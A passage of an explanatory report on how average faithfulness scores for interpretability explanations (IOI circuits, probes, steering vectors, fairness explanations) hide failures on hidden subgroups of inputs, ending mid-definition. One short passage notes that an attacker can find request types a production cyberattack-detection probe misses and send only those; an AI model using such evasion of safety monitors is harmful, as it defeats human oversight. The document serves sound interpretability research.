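# Explanations that hold on average but fail on hidden subgroups of inputs

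## Background: what is being explained, and how an average hides a failure

A trained neural network turns inputs into outputs through steps it learned from data rather than steps someone wrote down. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover those steps from the network's internal workings. An explanation in this field is a claim about how a network computes its output, for instance that a handful of components determines which name ends a sentence, or that a certain internal unit responds to the colour blue. Researchers usually test an explanation on a set of inputs and report a single aggregate score, averaged over the whole set.

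An explanation can have a high aggregate score and still be wrong for some inputs. If those inputs share a property, they form a subgroup (often called a "slice" in the literature). The subgroup is hidden if no label in the test data marks that property. An explanation's faithfulness gap is the difference between its aggregate score and its score on a subgroup, or between its scores on two subgroups. These gaps matter most to people who want to base safety claims on interpretability. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues that an explanation cannot support safety guarantees without a procedure for checking that it is faithful to the model. A single average over mostly harmless inputs is a weak check of faithfulness.

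### Circuits, probes and labelled features

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Most explanations are claims about what these numbers represent or which parts of the model use them next.

A circuit is a small part of a model's computation graph that, according to the researchers who found it, carries out a task. The graph's nodes are components such as attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Its edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads. According to one circuit explanation, 26 of them complete a certain kind of sentence with the right person's name, and the rest contribute little to that task.

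A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property. To find out whether a layer carries information about grammar, for example, they collect its activations on words whose part of speech they already know, fit a logistic regression to tell nouns from verbs, and test it on new words. Success shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Probes are also used outside research. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. If a probe's score on a request passes a set threshold, it can trigger a safeguard.

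Many researchers now describe activations in terms of features. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a feature as a structure in the space of activations that predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on how the model expresses it. In their example, a neuron's activation is large when the current word is "blue" and near zero otherwise, and turning it up or down shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things, so "blue" is a reasonable label for the neuron. Real neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a few active units, called latents, from a large dictionary. A person or another language model then examines the inputs that activate a latent and writes a label for it. This label serves as the explanation, and it can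 be wrong. Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features sparse autoencoders extract may be illusory or may have no causal role.

### Ablation and faithfulness

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes or outputs. The usual way to test a circuit's faithfulness is to disable everything outside the circuit, run the model, and compare its output with that of the intact model. Researchers disable a component by ablating it, which means replacing its activation with another value to remove its contribution.

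Zero is the simplest replacement value, but it is arbitrary, and later components may depend on the usual level of the activation they receive. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average over a reference set of inputs, which removes only what varies across that set. Resample ablation substitutes the value the component takes on one other input. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that these choices partly determine what the circuit has to do. For example, under zero ablation, a circuit for choosing the right name must include the components that determine that a name comes next at all. Under mean ablation, the averages preserve that information, so the circuit only has to choose between names.

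Researchers also disagree about what the score should measure. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, notes that faithfulness is "often defined ad hoc" and splits it into two measures: how well the circuit performs the task, and how closely its behaviour resembles the model's. This report uses "faithfulness" only for the second, so a circuit that does the task better than the model does is unfaithful.

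### The indirect object identification task

The standard test bed for circuits is a task called indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 completes short sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, and John, whose name appears twice, is the subject. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, describes IOI as the most-replicated task in the circuit-discovery literature.

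Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects. Each template comes in two name orders, labeled with A for the correct answer and B for the repeated subject. In the ABBA order the answer comes first, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the BABA order the subject comes first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary" in both. Because the data includes both orders, a model that always chose the first name, or always the second, would be right only half the time.

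The task also has a corrupted version, the ABC prompts, which use three different names. Miller and colleagues give the example "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The prompt is still grammatical, but no name repeats, so no answer is correct. These prompts supply the replacement values for ablation. Wang and colleagues averaged each head's activation over ABC prompts from the same template, because an average over ordinary IOI prompts would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which the circuit has to detect.

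The score is the logit difference. A logit is the raw number a model assigns to each possible next token before it converts those numbers into probabilities, and the logit difference is the correct name's logit minus the other name's. Over 100,000 prompts GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, and it ranked the correct name higher 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues explained this with a circuit of 26 attention heads, each at particular token positions. They claimed that it implements an algorithm of three steps:

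1. Find all the names in the sentence.
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the name that remains.

Ablating everything outside the circuit reduced the mean logit difference by 0.46, or 13%, so the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance. This is an aggregate score, and *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) later reported that the same circuit can produce outputs very different from the full model's, even on inputs from the original task.

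### How medical imaging met the problem first

The study of hidden subgroups began with medical classifiers. A label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look different on a scan and need different responses, but a test set that records only "cancer" or "no cancer" yields one score for all of them. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "hidden stratification" for the presence of hidden subgroups on which a model does much worse than its average. They found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subgroups and described three ways to measure the effect.

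In schema completion, an expert lists the subgroups in advance and labels the test data accordingly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a model that detects hip fractures on pelvic X-rays. Its sensitivity, the share of real fractures it catches, was 0.981 overall but 0.900 on subtle fractures and 0.911 on fractures of the femoral neck. The method misses any subgroup the expert does not think of, and labelling every conceivable one is slow or impossible.

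In error auditing, a reviewer looks for a pattern in the model's mistakes, then labels only the subgroups that look suspicious and measures the model's performance on them. This takes less work, but it depends on the reviewer noticing the pattern, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubted that it would reliably catch rare subgroups on which the model does very badly.

In algorithmic measurement, a program first searches for subgroups, typically by clustering the test inputs according to the model's internal representations of them and comparing error rates between clusters. Later work calls this kind of automatic search slice discovery. A person still has to examine the clusters and identify what, if anything, their members share.

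The best-known case comes from an audit by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, who tested how well a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays detected pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors commonly treat the condition by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. A radiologist who reviewed the model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The team then labelled the test cases by treatment and measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one (chance is 0.5). It was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one. The model was apparently relying in part on the drain as a sign of the disease. Four fifths of the positive test cases had drains, so the overall figure mostly reflected treated patients and hid the model's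 worse performance on untreated patients, whose condition can kill them.

A simple clustering program partly rediscovered the split. Drains appeared in 84% of the cases in its low-error cluster and 17% of those in its high-error cluster. On a second dataset, of bone and joint X-rays, the same program found no meaningful separation, although hand labelling had shown large differences. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) still describes medical imaging models in use without the records needed to check subgroups. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies from 0.61 to 0.92 across automatically discovered subgroups of chest X-rays, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by patient and image records.

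### The arithmetic of an average

The same arithmetic applies whether the score measures a classifier's accuracy or an explanation's faithfulness. Divide the test set into k subgroups that do not overlap. Let p₁ to pₖ be their prevalences, meaning their shares of all inputs, and let s₁ to sₖ be the average scores within them. The aggregate score S is then

S = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₖsₖ

Suppose an explanation scores 0.97 on 98% of the inputs and 0.10 on the other 2%. Its average score is 0.98 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.10 ≈ 0.953. The explanation is nearly worthless for one input in fifty, and the faithfulness gap on that subgroup is 0.85, but most readers would take an average of 0.953 for a success.

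A small subgroup can move the average only by a limited amount. Suppose a subgroup has prevalence p and score s, and the average score on all other inputs is r, so the overall average is S = (1 − p)r + ps. If scores lie between a and b and r stays fixed, lowering s from b to a lowers S by p(b − a). On a scale from 0 to 1, complete failure on 2% of inputs therefore lowers S by at most 0.02. A drop of that size is easy to overlook next to the effect of other choices in the experiment. For example, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 26-head IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 under mean ablation and 0.644 under resample ablation.

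Rearranged, the formula gives the lowest subgroup score possible for a known aggregate. If no score exceeds 1, then s is at least 1 − (1 − S)/p. An aggregate of 0.95 therefore guarantees a score of at least 0.5 on a subgroup that makes up 10% of the inputs, but it guarantees nothing for a subgroup that makes up 5% or less.

The hip-fracture figures show the effect in real data. Subtle fractures were 38 of 643 cases, about 6%. Including them lowers the model's overall sensitivity by only half a percentage point, from roughly 0.986 to 0.981, even though the model misses one in ten subtle fractures and about one in seventy of the others. The same can happen with circuits. In one of the IOI test sets that Zhang and colleagues used, GPT-2 small itself chooses the wrong name on 225 of 26,000 prompts. A circuit that reproduced none of those errors would lose less than one percentage point of overall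 agreement with the model, and the circuits they tested missed most such errors.

The limit of p times the range applies only to bounded scores. Faithfulness measured as a ratio of logit differences is unbounded, so an overshoot on some inputs can cancel a shortfall on others. For example, a circuit that scores 1.3 on half the prompts and 0.7 on the other half averages a perfect 1.0. Prevalence is also measured on the test set and may differ greatly in use. If the 2% subgroup in the example made up 20% of real traffic, the aggregate would drop from 0.953 to about 0.80 with no change in the model or the explanation.

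### Why rarity says nothing about harm

The formula weights each subgroup only by its prevalence, so it ignores that errors on a common subgroup can do less harm than errors on a rare one. In the bone and joint X-rays, degenerative joint disease made up 43% of the abnormal cases, and the model detected it poorly, with an area under the curve of 0.76 against 0.91 overall. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues judged this unlikely to matter to patients, because the disease is seldom an urgent or surprising finding. Untreated pneumothorax was a minority of its class, but missing it can be fatal. They also cite a rough truism of medicine that serious disease is less common than mild disease. If so, an average gives the least weight to the patients at most risk.

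Failures on rare subgroups are not always dangerous. For example, a circuit that fails only on sentences about one particular shop has failed on something trivial. Someone who knows what the model is for has to judge the stakes separately. This is easy with a probe for cyberattack requests, since detecting them is the reason for having the probe, even though they may be a tiny share of traffic. An attacker who finds a kind of request that the probe misses can also increase that share by sending only requests of that kind.

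### Model failure and explanation failure

In the X-ray cases, the model fails by giving the wrong diagnosis for some patients. An explanation can also fail, by misdescribing what the model does on a subgroup. Either failure can occur without the other.

GPT-2 small's accuracy on IOI depends on the prompts. It gave the right name on 79.7% of the prompts in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), compared with 99.3% of those Wang and colleagues used. The wrong names are a model failure and don't count against a circuit meant to explain the model. A circuit that produced the same wrong names for the same reasons would be perfectly faithful, and would be what an engineer needs to find the cause of the mistakes.

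An explanation can fail on inputs that the model handles well, as the three-step algorithm does when both names occur twice. The algorithm discards every name that occurs twice, so it should break down when "Mary was happy" is inserted between the two halves of the ABBA example above. Yet Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that GPT-2 small still favours "Mary" here, with about 89% confidence. Wang and colleagues had tried similar passages and found that the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, which is worse than usual but far better than an algorithm with no names left to choose from would do.

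The circuit also unexpectedly outperforms the model it was meant to explain when the indirect object is repeated. Nainani and colleagues divided the circuit's mean logit difference by the model's and got 0.895 on ordinary IOI prompts, 1.285 when the indirect object appeared twice and 2.586 when it appeared three times. They traced this to the ablation, which cuts off the heads that detect duplicates from every name except the second mention of the subject. The circuit therefore always suppresses the subject and gives the right answer, while the full model processes two repeated names at once. They were fairly hopeful, because the new circuits they derived for these prompts reused every head of the original and added only some connections. But the original circuit, with its original explanation, was still wrong about this subgroup.

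An accuracy check would not have caught this discrepancy, because the model usually gives the right name on these prompts and the circuit almost always does. The discrepancy appears only when the circuit's output is compared with the model's output on the same inputs, whether or not the model's output is correct.

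## Scoring each input before taking an average

To compare a circuit with its model on individual inputs, a researcher runs both on every prompt in the test set and scores each prompt before averaging. The researcher keeps the individual scores for sorting and grouping. Circuit researchers mostly use three scores, which measure different things, so the same prompt can do well on one and badly on another.

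### Three scores for a single prompt

The share of logit difference recovered looks only at the two competing answers. Let m(x) be the full model's logit difference on prompt x, and let c(x) be the circuit's, with everything outside the circuit ablated. The share is

r(x) = c(x) / m(x)

A score of 100% means the gap between the two names is the same in the circuit as in the model. Above 100%, the circuit's gap is larger in the same direction, and below zero, the circuit and the model rank the two names in opposite order. No other word affects the score. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gave the correct name an average probability of 49%, so about half went to other tokens. A circuit could redistribute that half in any way and keep the same r(x), as long as the gap between the two names didn't change.

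KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary. If p(t) is the probability that the model gives to token t, and q(t) is the probability that the circuit gives to it, then

KL(x) = Σₜ p(t) ln(p(t) / q(t))

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit. It does not show which tokens differ, or whether the circuit is more or less confident than the model. In theory a language model never outputs a probability of exactly zero, but *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reports that rounding produces exact zeros, for instance in the small open model Pythia-160M. The divergence can then be infinite, and one such prompt makes the average infinite too.

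Agreement records only the chosen answer:

a(x) = 1 if the circuit and the model rank the same candidate first, and 0 otherwise

Zhang and colleagues compute agreement over a fixed set of candidates, which for IOI is the two names. The circuit agrees with the model on an input when both choose the same candidate, even if that candidate is wrong. Agreement doesn't measure how close the decision was.

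KL divergence and agreement can rank the same inputs in opposite order. Suppose the two names are the only possible outputs. If the model's logit difference is 0.1 and the circuit's is −0.1, the preferred name changes and agreement is 0, but the KL divergence is only 0.005. If the model's logit difference is 4 and the circuit's is 1, agreement is 1, but the KL divergence is 0.24, nearly fifty times as large as in the first case.

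### The spread behind the 87%

Miller and colleagues provided the clearest early evidence that individual scores matter for circuits when they re-examined the IOI circuit and its published score of 87%. They kept the original method, mean ablation of the heads outside the circuit, but computed the share recovered separately for each prompt. The interquartile range, which spans the middle half of the prompts, was up to 50 percentage points wide, and some outliers scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not for many single prompts.

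Part of the spread followed the order of the names. BABA prompts, where the repeated name comes first, scored consistently higher than ABBA prompts, and the published figure pools the two. Changing the ablation also shifted the whole distribution. The IOI circuit is a claim about particular connections between heads, and when Miller and colleagues ablated all other connections instead of whole heads, the median prompt scored well over 100%.

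They found similar variation in a circuit that completes the documentation of Python functions in a four-layer model, where the score was the probability of the correct answer. The problem is therefore not confined to one task or to scores that are ratios. They think an ideal circuit should have low variance across a task's inputs. Otherwise, its good average may come partly from overshoots that cancel shortfalls. They recommended evaluating circuits in the worst case as well as the average case.

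### Dividing before or after averaging

There are two ways to turn these shares into one number. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then divided, which gives a ratio of means:

mean of c(x) / mean of m(x)

The alternative is to divide for each prompt and then average, which gives a mean of ratios:

mean of [c(x) / m(x)]

The two can differ enormously. Here is an invented test set of three prompts:

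| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Share recovered | Absolute gap | Same name preferred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 90% | 0.4 | yes |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 90% | 0.4 | yes |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −900% | 1.0 | no |

The circuit's logit differences add up to 6.3 and the model's to 8.1, so the ratio of means is 78%. The mean of ratios is (90 − 900 + 90) / 3, or −240%. The ratio of means suggests a decent circuit with room for improvement, while the mean of ratios suggests one that does the opposite of the model. The median share, 90%, is higher than both and doesn't reflect how badly the circuit did on the prompt that scored −900%.

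The mean of ratios can be higher or lower than the ratio of means, because a small denominator magnifies errors in either direction. In Miller and colleagues' data, the mean of ratios was substantially higher. If the circuit's logit difference on the third prompt were 1.1 instead of −0.9, the absolute gap would still be 1.0, but the share would be 1,100%, the mean of ratios 427% and the ratio of means 102%.

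The ratio of means is a weighted average of the individual shares, with each prompt weighted by its fraction of the model's total logit difference. In the table, the first two prompts have weights of about 49% each, and the third has a weight of 1.2%, although it makes up a third of the test set. Prompts on which the model is nearly undecided therefore count for much less than their share of the test set, and an explanation can fail on a subgroup of such prompts with little effect on the score.

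Prompts that the model gets wrong have negative weights. Suppose the model's logit differences are 4, 4 and −1, and the circuit's are 3.4, 3.4 and 0.2. Both sets add up to 7, so the ratio of means is 100%. But the circuit's logit difference is 0.6 too low on each of the first two prompts, and this is canceled by the third, where it is 1.2 too high because the circuit picks the correct name and the model picks the wrong one.

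Something similar happens with the real IOI circuit. Zhang and colleagues gave it a score of 0.956, using a version of the ratio of means that first subtracts the score of an empty circuit. On the same test, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of those the model gets wrong. The model's errors are so rare that average agreement also hides this failure, unless someone looks at which prompts scored 0.

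### Are the extreme scores an artefact?

Wu and colleagues accept that scores vary widely from prompt to prompt but consider this variance "largely benign". They argue that extreme scores mostly come from dividing by a number close to zero. They see a much more serious problem in a separate finding, that different prompt templates engage different circuits.

They worked with GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on three tasks: IOI, choosing a singular or plural verb to match its subject, and completing a range of years with a later year. Their score is the circuit's change in output divided by the model's when a corrupted prompt is replaced with the ordinary one. The scores still varied when they searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, so the variation does not arise only because a circuit found by averaging over many prompts suits some of them better than others. On one verb template, the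 circuit nearly matched the model on most prompts, but on one prompt the gap between them was about 20 times the model's own change.

They then compared these relative errors with the absolute gaps. The relative error was largest on prompts where the model's change was close to zero, while the absolute gap tended to grow with the size of the model's change. So a very large relative error usually didn't mean that the circuit's output was very different from the model's.

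Wu and colleagues explain the worse ratios on weak outputs by a pattern they call selective contribution scaling. Between a prompt with a strong output and one with a weak output, the most important connections lose most of their contribution, while the many minor ones, which the circuit leaves out, change little. Suppose the connections inside a circuit contribute 10 on one prompt and those outside contribute 1. The circuit's share is 91%. On a weaker prompt the contributions might be 1 and 0.8. The share drops to 56%, although the absolute gap between the circuit and the full model has narrowed from 1 to 0.8.

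For this reason they prefer the ratio of means, which is more lenient towards prompts with weak outputs. They add that circuit-discovery algorithms usually average each connection's importance over all the prompts, so the ratio of means matches the algorithm's search criterion. This second reason is less persuasive here, because a score that matches the search method will also miss what that method misses.

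We can test Wu and colleagues' reply on the three-prompt example if we assume that the corrupted prompts favour neither name, so that their denominator equals the plain logit difference. They are right that the ratio exaggerates the failure on the third prompt. The share there is −900%, compared with 90% on the other prompts, but the absolute gap is only two and a half times as large. The circuit still prefers the wrong name, though. When the model is nearly undecided, a modest gap is enough to reverse the answer, and a reversed answer is not benign if the circuit is supposed to explain which answer the model gives.

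Researchers can check how much of the problem comes from close decisions. Zhang and colleagues matched prompts the model got right with prompts it got wrong, so that its lead for its preferred answer was equally large in both groups. On some tasks, this removed the difference in agreement between correct answers and errors. For one circuit that answers science questions in Llama 3.1, agreement on the model's correct answers was 80.0% overall but only 46.7% on the matched ones, below the 54.9% on its errors. On IOI, however, every circuit they tested still reproduced correct choices better than equally close errors, so small margins cannot fully explain the difference there.

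Taking the ratio of means can still leave a small denominator, because the denominator can be small for a whole subgroup. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports one prompt variant on which an empty circuit scored almost the same as the full model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The faithfulness formula divides by the difference between those two scores, so two estimates of the same circuit's faithfulness could differ by about 122 percentage points just because they used different samples of test prompts. For the study's sequence-completion task, the equivalent figure was between 2.8 and 7.5 points. The ratio is close to meaningless for a subgroup like this, and the absolute gap is safer to report.

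### Smooth averages in steering

The same problem occurs with steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. To build one for honesty, for example, they can record the activations on honest and dishonest answers to the same questions and take the average difference. If adding this vector makes the model more honest, they may conclude that the direction represents honesty. Researchers have often tested this kind of explanation by averaging over inputs.

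Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, scored each input by the change in logit difference:

Δ(x) = logit difference with steering − logit difference without steering

The logit difference here is the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the answer that does not. An input is "anti-steerable" if steering lowers this difference (Δ(x) is negative), making the intended answer less likely. The tests covered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets, using steering vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven types had a positive effect on average, but about a third of the inputs were anti-steerable, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

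An average can hide inputs on which steering has the opposite effect. If steering at strength 1 raises the logit difference by 2 on 60% of inputs and lowers it by 1 on the other 40%, the average effect is +0.8. If both effects grow in proportion to the strength, the average rises smoothly with strength. An informal note, *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, describes such a case in a dataset about gun rights, where the average rose smoothly while a significant fraction of examples moved in the opposite direction. It also describes a sparse autoencoder latent that seemed important for the whole IOI task but turned out to be involved only in BABA prompts.

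Division cannot have inflated the reversals in the steering results, because Δ(x) is a plain difference. However, the share of anti-steerable inputs counts a tiny negative change the same as a large one. If a vector has no real effect on a dataset, Δ(x) will be negative for about half the inputs by chance, so a share of 50% need not mean that a coherent subgroup has a reversed effect.

Some datasets do seem to contain distinct groups of inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested each input at seven steering strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured the slope of the response. Among their 40 datasets, those with weak typical effects often had two clusters of inputs, and in some of them one cluster had a negative slope. The position of the answer explained part of the variation. Steering worked better in some datasets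 when the intended answer was option A and in others when it was option B, even though the researchers had balanced the options when they built the vectors. A vector whose effect depends on the letter of the answer represents the behaviour only partially at best.

Increasing the steering strength does not solve the problem. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of its prompts showed no meaningful shift at standard strengths. At a strength of 8, almost all of them shifted, but the model's text often became incoherent or went off topic.

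### Matching the score to the claim

No single score is right for every purpose. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, studied explanations that name the input features behind a single decision, such as the reasons a lender gives for refusing a loan. They break a faithfulness test into the comparisons it makes, the rule for judging each comparison, and how it combines the judgements. They prove that three established tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that this happens because "faithful" leaves open exactly what an explanation claims, not because any of the tests is defective. Anyone choosing a test has to justify the choice by what the explanation claims and what people will use it for.

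Their framework deals with one decision at a time, but the same reasoning applies to circuits and test sets. If the claim is that a circuit carries most of the signal separating two names, the ratio of means is a fair summary, preferably reported with the absolute gaps. If the claim is that the circuit reproduces the model's whole prediction, the score should be KL divergence, since the logit difference leaves out every other token. If someone wants to use the circuit to find out why the model makes certain mistakes, the score should be agreement on those mistakes. For a steering vector, the natural score is the signed change on each input, and a report should give the share of inputs where the change went the wrong way along with the average.

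The choice of summary can also decide which of two explanations looks better. Suppose circuit A has an absolute gap of 0.5 on each of 1,000 prompts, while circuit B has a gap of 0.2 on 950 prompts and 4.0 on the other 50, all from one subgroup.

| Summary of the gaps | Circuit A | Circuit B | Better circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.39 | B |
| 90th percentile | 0.50 | 0.20 | B |
| 99th percentile | 0.50 | 4.00 | A |
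| Worst subgroup | 0.50 | 4.00 | A |

Someone who needs a rough account of typical behaviour should probably choose B, but someone who needs to rely on the explanation for every kind of input should choose A. Even a high percentile can be a weak test, because the 90th percentile misses any failure that affects fewer than 10% of inputs. Raising the percentile helps, but estimating an extreme one reliably takes many more samples.

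The single worst prompt is a poor substitute for the worst subgroup. Wu and colleagues point out that a circuit can match the model on one input by coincidence while computing something quite different on others. On one of their prompts, the relative error was 0.27 for a circuit of 31 connections but rose to about 80 for larger circuits, even though these should have been closer to the full model. Averaging over a group of similar prompts reduces the effect of such coincidences.

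The *Interpretability Illusion* note recommends publishing the variance together with the mean. This takes little effort and would have revealed a problem in most of the cases above. But variance and percentiles show only that some inputs score badly, not whether those inputs have anything in common. In the table, circuit B's 99th percentile would be 4.0 even if its 50 failures were scattered at random. A worst-subgroup score distinguishes scattered failures from failures concentrated in a subgroup, but only if someone has already sorted the prompts into subgroups.

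## Splitting the test inputs by labels already available

The easiest way to check for a faithfulness gap is to use labels already in the test data. Once researchers have a score for every input, they can use a spreadsheet to group the scores by any label, such as the prompt's template or the question's language, and average each group without running the model again. The resulting table shows each group's size, its average score and how far that average is from the aggregate score.

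### Two measures of the gap

Fairness researchers were already doing this with explanations of decisions about people. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022, *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*) asked whether the explanations are equally faithful for men and women, or for people of different races. The explanations were simple models that imitate a more complicated one. They measured faithfulness, which they call "fidelity", by how well the simple model's outputs match the complicated model's.

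Let S be the fidelity over all inputs and sⱼ the fidelity on group j. The two measures are:

maximum fidelity gap from average = S − (the lowest sⱼ)

mean fidelity gap between subgroups = the average of |sⱼ − sₖ| over all pairs of groups

The maximum gap from average is how much the aggregate overstates fidelity for the worst-off group. The mean gap between subgroups measures how unequal the groups are overall, but because it is an average, it can hide a single group with low fidelity. Suppose nine of ten equal-sized groups have a fidelity of 0.95 and the tenth has 0.65. The maximum gap from average is 0.27, but the mean gap between subgroups is only 0.06 because the weak group appears in just 9 of the 45 pairs.

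The maximum gap from average has a different weakness, which is easiest to see with two groups. If the worse-off group has prevalence p, then

gap from average = (1 − p) × gap between the two groups

A large group pulls the average towards its own score, so the bigger the worse-scoring group is, the smaller its gap from the average looks.

Balagopalan and colleagues trained a neural network and a logistic regression on each of four datasets and explained both with four methods. LIME fits a linear model to the original model's behaviour around one input. SHAP divides a single prediction among the input's features. The other two methods fit one simple model to the whole dataset, either a small decision tree or a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. These are the gaps for LIME explanations of the neural networks, in percentage points of agreement with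 the network's yes-or-no predictions:

| Dataset | Prediction | Records | Groups | Maximum gap from average | Mean gap between subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 48,842 | 2 sexes | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| LSAC | Law student passes the bar exam | 20,427 | 5 races | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| MIMIC | Patient dies in intensive care | 21,139 | 2 sexes | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | Defendant re-offends | 6,150 | 2 races | 0.9 | 2.4 |

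This was hard to see from the aggregate scores. Fidelity on the law students, measured by the area under the ROC curve, was 93.5% overall but 9.8 points lower for the race with the lowest fidelity.

In the income data, the gap from average is a third of the gap between the sexes. By the formula above, the sex with the less faithful explanations must therefore make up about two thirds of the records. For the two methods that fit one simple model to a whole dataset, the largest group had the lowest fidelity in 7 of 16 cases, which an auditor who checked only minorities would have missed.

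The models and explanations had no access to anyone's sex or race, but Balagopalan and colleagues found that other features revealed this information. When they restricted the hospital data to ten features that reveal little about a patient's sex, the accuracy gaps for the tree and the additive model fell to between 0 and 0.6 points. SHAP had no gaps when it used every feature, but only because its contributions then add up exactly to the model's output. Gaps appeared when they limited SHAP to fewer features, as people often do to keep explanations readable.

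A fidelity gap can also make the model look more or less fair than it is. If a model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, but its explanation predicts 55% and 45%, the explanation shows a 10-point gap instead of the model's 20-point gap. In general, the difference between two groups' average outputs in the explanation equals the difference in the model plus the difference between the groups' average errors, where an error is the explanation's output minus the model's. Positive and negative errors can cancel within a group, so equal average errors do not guarantee that individual explanations are equally good.

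*Fairness and Explainability* (Zhao, Wang and Derr, 2023) proposed two further measures, both based on the inputs with the highest-quality explanations, say the top 20%. The first compares the share of each group that falls in this set, and the second compares the average explanation quality of each group's members within it. Both measures ignore everything below the cutoff, so two groups can look equal even if the remaining explanations for one of them are far worse. Applying the same comparisons to the bottom 20% would be better for finding failures.

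### Which attributes make a model's own explanations misleading

Language models can also explain their answers in words, and labels can show where those explanations go wrong. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar questions from seven datasets. In most of the datasets, the two questions in a pair describe real cases that differ in at most two attributes, for instance two patients who differ only in age. Five predictor models saw the tested model's answer to one question and guessed its answer to the other, with and without its explanation. If the explanation is faithful, it should make the guesses more accurate. The score is

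(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

which is the share of the predictors' mistakes that the explanation removes. For Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, accuracy rose from 71.6% to 81.2%, so its explanations removed about a third of the mistakes.

That score pools all seven datasets. One of them, Moral Machines, asks whom a car should spare in an unavoidable crash. On its 1,000 pairs, Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%, meaning the predictors made about 30% more mistakes with the explanation than without it. Anyone who relied on the overall score would have wrongly trusted the explanations on these ethical questions.

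Mayne and colleagues also looked for the attributes behind the worst explanations. They call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it, which happened in 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. For each attribute they computed a relative risk:

relative risk = (share highly misleading when the attribute differs within the pair) / (share highly misleading when it does not)

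In a dataset on the recurrence of breast cancer, explanations were 1.83 times as likely to be highly misleading when radiation therapy changed as when it stayed the same. In a dataset on income, this relative risk was 1.60 for education (the paper's main text gives about 1.4) and 1.29 for occupation, but about 1.0 for race, sex and age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly struggle to put into words how they use the attributes that matter to the task, and are not hiding social bias. Importance alone does not explain the pattern, however, because the degree of malignancy had the most influence on the models' answers about breast cancer but a relative risk close to 1.

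A relative risk of 1.0 for race shows only that changing race is about as misleading as the average change, because the pairs in which race stays the same differ in some other attribute. It doesn't measure whether explanations are equally faithful for people of different races, which would require grouping the cases by race. Some individual explanations also still fail. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and gave a principle of not intervening as its reason. When the sexes were reversed, it chose to swerve into the men.

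### Splitting by whether the model was right

Any test set with an answer key supplies one more label for free, namely whether the model answered correctly. Zhang and colleagues used it to test circuits. They sort the prompts by the full model's answers and compute agreement separately in each group:

A_ok = the share of correctly answered prompts on which the circuit chooses the model's answer

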